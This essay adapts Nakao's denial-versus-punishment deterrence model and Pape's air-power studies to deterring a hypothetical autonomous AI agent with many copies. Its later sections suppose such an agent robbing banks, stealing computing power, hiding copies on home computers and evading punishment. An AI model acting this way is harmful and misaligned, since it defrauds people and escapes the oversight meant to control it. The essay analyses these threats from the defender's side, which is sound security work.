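A defender divides its military capacity, *Q*, between denial, *D*, and punishment, *P*. An aggressor sees the division and then either attacks or leaves things as they are. The defender's only aim is to avoid a war.

Denial affects who would win. If *M* is the aggressor's strength, the defender's chance of winning is

*w* = *D*³/(*D*³ + *M*³)

Economists call a formula like this a contest function. The exponent, which is 3 in Nakao's numerical example, determines how much an advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. A defender half as strong as the aggressor wins one war in nine, an equally strong defender wins half, and one twice as strong wins eight in nine.

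Punishment has no effect on who wins. Each unit simply adds *c* to what the war costs the aggressor. If winning is worth *W* to the aggressor and losing costs it *L*, an attack is worth

(1 − *w*)·*W* − *w*·*L* − *c*·*P*

The aggressor attacks if this is more than the status quo is worth to it. The defender doesn't know how much the status quo is worth to the aggressor. In the example, *W* and *L* are both 5, *c* and *M* are both 2, and the status quo is equally likely to be worth anything from −5 to 5 to the aggressor.

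Suppose the defender has a budget of 2. If it spends everything on denial, it would win a war half the time, so an attack is worth 0 to the aggressor on average. The aggressor attacks if it values the status quo at less than 0, and the chance of peace is 50 percent. If the defender spends everything on punishment, it would certainly lose the war, but the aggressor would gain 5 and lose 4 to punishment. An attack is then worth 1, and the chance of peace is 40 percent.

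With these values, the chance of peace is *w* + *P*/5, up to a maximum of 100 percent. Each unit of punishment therefore adds 20 percentage points until the chance reaches that maximum, however many units the defender already has. Denial adds very little at first, then a lot, then little again, because a small army has almost no chance of stopping a much larger one, and an army that already wins nearly every time gains little from more troops.

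The best strategy depends on the budget. Below 1.51, the defender should spend everything on punishment. Between 1.51 and 2.86, it should spend everything on denial. Above 2.86, it should spend 2.86 on denial and the rest on punishment.

Nakao matches these ranges to real states. North Korea, which let its conventional forces decay while it built nuclear weapons, represents the weak defender. Germany, Italy and Japan represent the middle range, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council the strongest. These comparisons illustrate the model but don't test it. Germany, Italy and Japan also rely on American nuclear protection, and the model doesn't include alliances.

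In an extension, the defender also cares who wins if a war breaks out. Denial then becomes the better choice once the budget reaches 0.98, instead of 1.51, because it is still useful after deterrence fails.

### Putting an AI agent in the model

Nakao didn't apply the model to AI, but changing the values in his example suggests how an agent with many copies might alter the defender's choice. These calculations are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the quantities for a real agent.

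Suppose the agent can replace its losses so easily that a unit of punishment harms it by 0.5 instead of 2. Punishment alone is best only for budgets below about 0.64, and denial alone is best from there up to about 4.49. Denial is now best over a much wider range of budgets, but it is no more effective than before. A defender with a budget of 1 could previously get a 20 percent chance of peace from punishment, but its best option is now denial, which gives an 11 percent chance.

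Having many copies may also make the agent better at attacking. If its strength doubles to 4 as well, the lower threshold rises to about 1.88 and the upper one to about 7.3. A defender with a budget of 1 should go back to punishment, but the chance of peace is then only 5 percent.

| Budget | Nakao's values | Punishment a quarter as effective | Also an agent twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | punishment, 20% | denial, 11% | punishment, 5% |
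| 2 | denial, 50% | denial, 50% | denial, 11% |
| 4 | mixture, 97% | denial, 89% | denial, 50% |

Each cell gives the best strategy and the resulting chance of peace. If the agent's strength doubled but punishment kept its full effect, punishment alone would be best at every budget. Extra copies therefore favour denial when they make the agent harder to hurt, and punishment when they make it harder to stop. The larger effect could depend on the target. For example, a thousand copies may be no better than one at getting past a transfer limit, but much better at searching a large network for a flaw.

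Nakao's example also assumes that losing a war would harm the aggressor as much as winning would benefit it. This is plausible for a state, but not for an agent that loses little by failing. If losing did no harm and the rest of the example stayed the same, punishment alone would be best at every budget. Even a perfect defence would then leave only a 50 percent chance of peace, because an agent that valued the status quo at less than 0 would rather attack and fail than do nothing.

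The other assumption is Nakao's requirement that the exponent be above 1, which makes a small defence nearly worthless against a strong attacker. If the exponent were exactly 1 and Nakao's other values stayed the same, the first units of denial would be the most useful. The defender should then spend a budget of up to about 1.16 entirely on denial and divide a larger one between denial and punishment. Computer security may resemble either case, depending on the attacker. Basic precautions stop most unskilled hackers, as Nye points out, but a skilled agent may get past everything except a very thorough defence.

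### Credibility, repetition and bargaining

In Nakao's model, punishment always follows an attack. If the aggressor instead expects it only a quarter of the time, the expected loss from each unit falls from 2 to 0.5, as it did when the agent could easily replace its losses. Doubtful threats and short recovery times therefore have the same effect on the defender's best strategy, but call for different remedies. A court could make its threat more believable by freezing accounts automatically, but that wouldn't help much if the agent had already backed up everything of value elsewhere.

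The model also allows only one attack. Even a defence that wins eight contests in nine will soon fail against an agent that loses nothing by trying again.

The two sides in the 2019 model also can't bargain. The model covers only how a defender prepares before a war, so a defender can't use it to decide whether to accept an offer from the agent or how much to hold in reserve for a long conflict. *Denial vs. Punishment* (Nakao, 2017) uses a more complicated model, in which two belligerents choose between attacking each other's forces and attacking what the other values. It combines two older ways of thinking about war, as a series of battles and as a process of bargaining.

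### Evidence from air campaigns

Historical research on air power favours denial. Pape (1996) argued in *Bombing to Win* that coercion in conventional wars succeeds by exploiting military weaknesses, so that the enemy can't achieve its political goals by fighting on. The accepted view at the time was that successful coercion depends on the threat to harm civilians.

In a later article, *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape says the book covered all 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War and examined Japan, Germany, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq in detail. For each case, he asked whether military pressure made the target accept the attacker's demands, and how much bombing had contributed compared with ground or naval forces. He found that denial was the most common reason for success. Attackers had used punishment more than any other strategic bombing strategy, but it was "rarely,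 if ever, effective".

Bombing also failed to coerce North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 but had some success in 1972. The 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, so heavier punishment can't explain the difference. North Vietnam was as determined as before, American resolve had if anything declined, and the military targets were nearly the same. Pape concludes that bombing worked better in 1972 because North Vietnam had switched to conventional warfare, and air power and South Vietnamese troops together could stop an open invasion.

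This comparison is useful because much stayed the same, but it isn't a controlled experiment, since by 1972 the United States was already withdrawing its troops and asking for less than it had in 1965. Pape claims the 1972 campaign was at least a modest success, because North Vietnam came to the negotiating table and stopped its operations in the South for several years.

In 1991, denial by air power took six weeks of bombing by the American-led coalition, which killed more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers and persuaded another 100,000 to desert. Pape concludes that coercion, even when it works, rarely saves much time or money compared with winning the war outright.

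Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, statistically analyzed all the attempts at air power coercion they could identify between 1917 and 1999. They tested whether attempts were more likely to work if they exploited military rather than civilian vulnerabilities, and whether the target's type of government or the attacker's demands mattered. *How Effective Is Air Power?* (The Dish, 2013) quotes their count of 19 successes in 53 cases (36 percent). Later scholars cite their work alongside Pape's as evidence that attacks on civilians rarely give an attacker much leverage.

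Insurgents may be a closer parallel to an agent with many copies, because they are dispersed and hard to eliminate. In a 2012 study, Monica Duffy Toft and Yuri Zhukov examined coercion against insurgents in the North Caucasus. Nakao reports that Toft and Zhukov, like Pape, found denial more effective than punishment.

### Criticism of Pape

Writers disagree about what counts as successful coercion. An article from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, argues that coercion has failed if surrender comes only after a decisive victory. By that standard, denial failed in both Europe and the Pacific during the Second World War and worked only sometimes in Korea and Vietnam. The article attributes decisive victories to combined air, land and sea campaigns, and accuses Pape of bias against strategic bombers.

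Pape counts Japan's surrender in 1945 as a case of successful coercion. Japan still had a large army at home, so its enemies had not won by brute force alone. But it had already lost its navy and its sea links to its empire, which a critic could reasonably call a decisive defeat. With only 40 cases, classifying a few differently could noticeably change the results.

Biddle accepts that punishment from the air is less effective than most people expect, but says that Pape paid too little attention to ground forces. Pape's later article gives them a central role in a strategy he calls "hammer and anvil". An army facing this strategy can gather to resist a ground attack, which exposes it to bombing, or scatter to avoid the bombs, which leaves it too weak to resist on the ground. An agent could face a similar choice between spreading its copies across home computers, where they are hard to find,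 and gathering them in a data centre, where they could run much larger computations.

A writer for War on the Rocks agrees that bombing is unlikely to make civilians revolt, especially in a totalitarian state, but thinks strategic bombing can work in all but the shortest wars by making decision-makers feel the damage. If so, punishment sometimes fails because it hurts the wrong people or stops too soon.

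The 1999 Kosovo war is also open to interpretation. Pape calls it the one case in a century where punishing civilians may have worked, but he thinks Milošević gave in mainly because he feared an invasion, since NATO had placed more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. According to Slantchev, NATO's reliance on air power helped because it gave Milošević few opportunities to cause casualties. Both explanations fit the outcome, and one war isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

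Pape's sample is also limited to air campaigns that took place. A threat of punishment that works perfectly leaves no campaign to study, so the sample will tend to make such threats look less effective than they are. The same is true of a defence so strong that nobody attacks it, so the sample is poor evidence about successful deterrence of either kind.

### What carries over to AI agents

These studies are mainly about compellence, which Pape calls coercion. He warns that a threat strong enough to deter may not be strong enough to compel, because people usually fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. This "aggressor's handicap" favours the defender in deterrence. An essay in The American Interest cites a study of 54 cases of deterrence between 1900 and 1980, in which defensive alliances with close political ties and even a little trade deterred aggression seven times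 out of eight. That is far better than 36 percent, but the two studies differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the difference between deterrence and compellence. The gap does suggest that bombing's poor record is a bad guide to whether punishment could deter an agent.

Punishment could work better on an agent that values the work its copies do than on a government, because the agent has nobody to pass the loss on to. Biddle explains that leaders are often willing to let their populations bear the pain of bombing, and may use secret police to keep order.

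The kind of denial that Pape studied is also harder to apply to software. Air forces achieved it largely by killing soldiers and destroying tanks and supply lines, which take months or years to replace. The same approach would only briefly disable an agent that can restore its copies within hours. Barriers around a bank account or a laboratory's data are a better way to deny the agent what it wants, because they don't depend on disabling it. But Pape's 40 air campaigns provide little evidence about such barriers.

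Even the insurgents of the North Caucasus differ from an agent, because they need food, shelter and recruits and can die in a failed attack, all of which a defender can exploit. An agent needs computing power and money, and may lose very little of either in a failed attempt.

Pape limits his argument to conventional wars. He accepts that the usual view of punishment is largely right for nuclear disputes, where the possible losses are enormous. The lesson is therefore that conventional bombing rarely did enough harm to outweigh what the target was fighting for, not that denial works and punishment doesn't in general. We can't tell from the history of bombing whether people can take enough from an AI agent to outweigh its gain, because that depends on the agent.

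### Where the next unit of spending should go

The deterrence condition implies that a defender choosing between more denial and more punishment should buy whichever lowers the agent's expected payoff more. Spending on denial reduces the agent's expected gain by the prize, *b*, multiplied by the fall in *p*. Spending on punishment raises its expected loss by *h* multiplied by the rise in *q*.

Suppose the prize is 1,000, and a bank can spend one more unit of money on either a better barrier, which would cut the agent's chance of success from 10 to 6 percent, or better investigators, who would raise its chance of punishment from 20 to 30 percent. The barrier would reduce the agent's expected gain by 40. If punishment would mean a loss of 200 for the agent, the investigators would add only 20 to its expected loss, so the bank should buy the barrier. If punishment would mean a loss of 600, the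 investigators would add 60 and be the better choice.

If the agent could rob any of ten banks, a barrier at one might only send it to another, while the threat of punishment would protect all ten. Punishment therefore has an advantage when there are many targets with different weaknesses, provided investigators can identify the agent. Denial works better when a few targets matter far more than the rest, or when one measure protects many targets, such as a repair to software that every bank uses.

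### When denial is enough

Pape's findings and Lonergan's recommendations for cyberspace both support putting denial first. This also makes sense for an agent that cannot be destroyed, because it may recover quickly from punishment or doubt that people would keep up a punishment for years. People may also be unable to prove which agent was responsible.

But denial deters by itself only if the agent loses something of value with each attempt and the defence keeps the expected gain below that loss. The defender must also control access to the prize. A laboratory can do this by locking up the only copy of a design, but not once thousands of people have downloaded it.

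Denial also has an advantage against small and ambiguous acts. The American Interest describes how Russia and China take steps too small to trigger US retaliation, such as quick land grabs and the gradual militarisation of disputed waters. The United States must either respond too weakly and lose ground or respond too strongly and risk war. Once the other side has what it wanted, punishment becomes compellence, an attempt to make it give up what it took. Defending the target directly avoids having to decide whether a small trespass deserves a large response. An agent that borrows a few minutes of computing time from each of a thousand companies would pose the same problem for punishment.

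### When punishment still works

Punishment can deter an indestructible agent if the loss people can impose, multiplied by the chance that they will impose it, is greater than what the agent would gain from the act, and if the agent can't quickly replace what it loses. The agent must also believe that people will trace the act to it, carry out the threat, and leave its property alone if it behaves.

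These conditions are most likely to hold for an agent that owns valuable assets within the reach of a court and relies on long-term contracts, and least likely for one that has hidden its copies, runs on stolen computing power and expects people to attack it whatever it does. Punishment may therefore be weakest against the agents that people most want to deter. A very weak defender may still have to rely on punishment, as in Nakao's model, if its barriers have almost no chance of stopping the agent, though neither denial nor punishment is likely to work well for it.

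### When each needs the other

Denial can make a limited punishment sufficient. Suppose an agent can gain 1,000, gives up 1 for each attempt, and has a 50 percent chance of being punished. If it also has a 50 percent chance of success, the punishment has to take more than 998 from it to deter it. If a barrier cuts its chance of success to 2 percent, a punishment of just over 38 is enough. A deterrer that can take at most 100 from the agent therefore needs the barrier for its punishment to work. The barrier alone would also fail, because the agent's expected gain of 20 would still exceed the 1 it gives up.

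Denial can also make punishment more believable. In Yamashita's account, Snyder called this the complementary effect of denial. One example was stationing American troops on a threatened border, where an attack on them would make American retaliation more likely. Snyder thought denial forces could also weaken a threat of punishment, perhaps because a government that has another way to fight looks less willing to use its worst weapons. For an AI agent, a monitored barrier could make punishment more believable by recording who attacked it. But a bank that loses nothing in failed attacks may not bother to punish them, and an agent that notices this will have little reason to stop.

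An essay in The American Interest argues for combining denial with punishment because an aggressor may then suffer losses twice, once while attacking and again afterwards. If deterrence fails, an aggressor that faces only punishment can still choose whether to take more, whereas a successful defence removes that choice. The essay is about protecting American allies, but this point is stronger for an agent that nobody can eliminate, because the defender will still have to deal with it afterwards.

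Another AI agent might divide its budget between denial and punishment differently from a human institution. It could repeat a punishment every few hours without tiring, so a rival's short recovery time would be less of an obstacle. It could also copy a good defence to all its servers at once. But if both agents had these abilities, each could quickly repair its losses and probe the other's defences. An agent would then have reason to spend on punishment only if it could reach something its rival couldn't quickly rebuild, such as a power contract or the trust of a trading partner.
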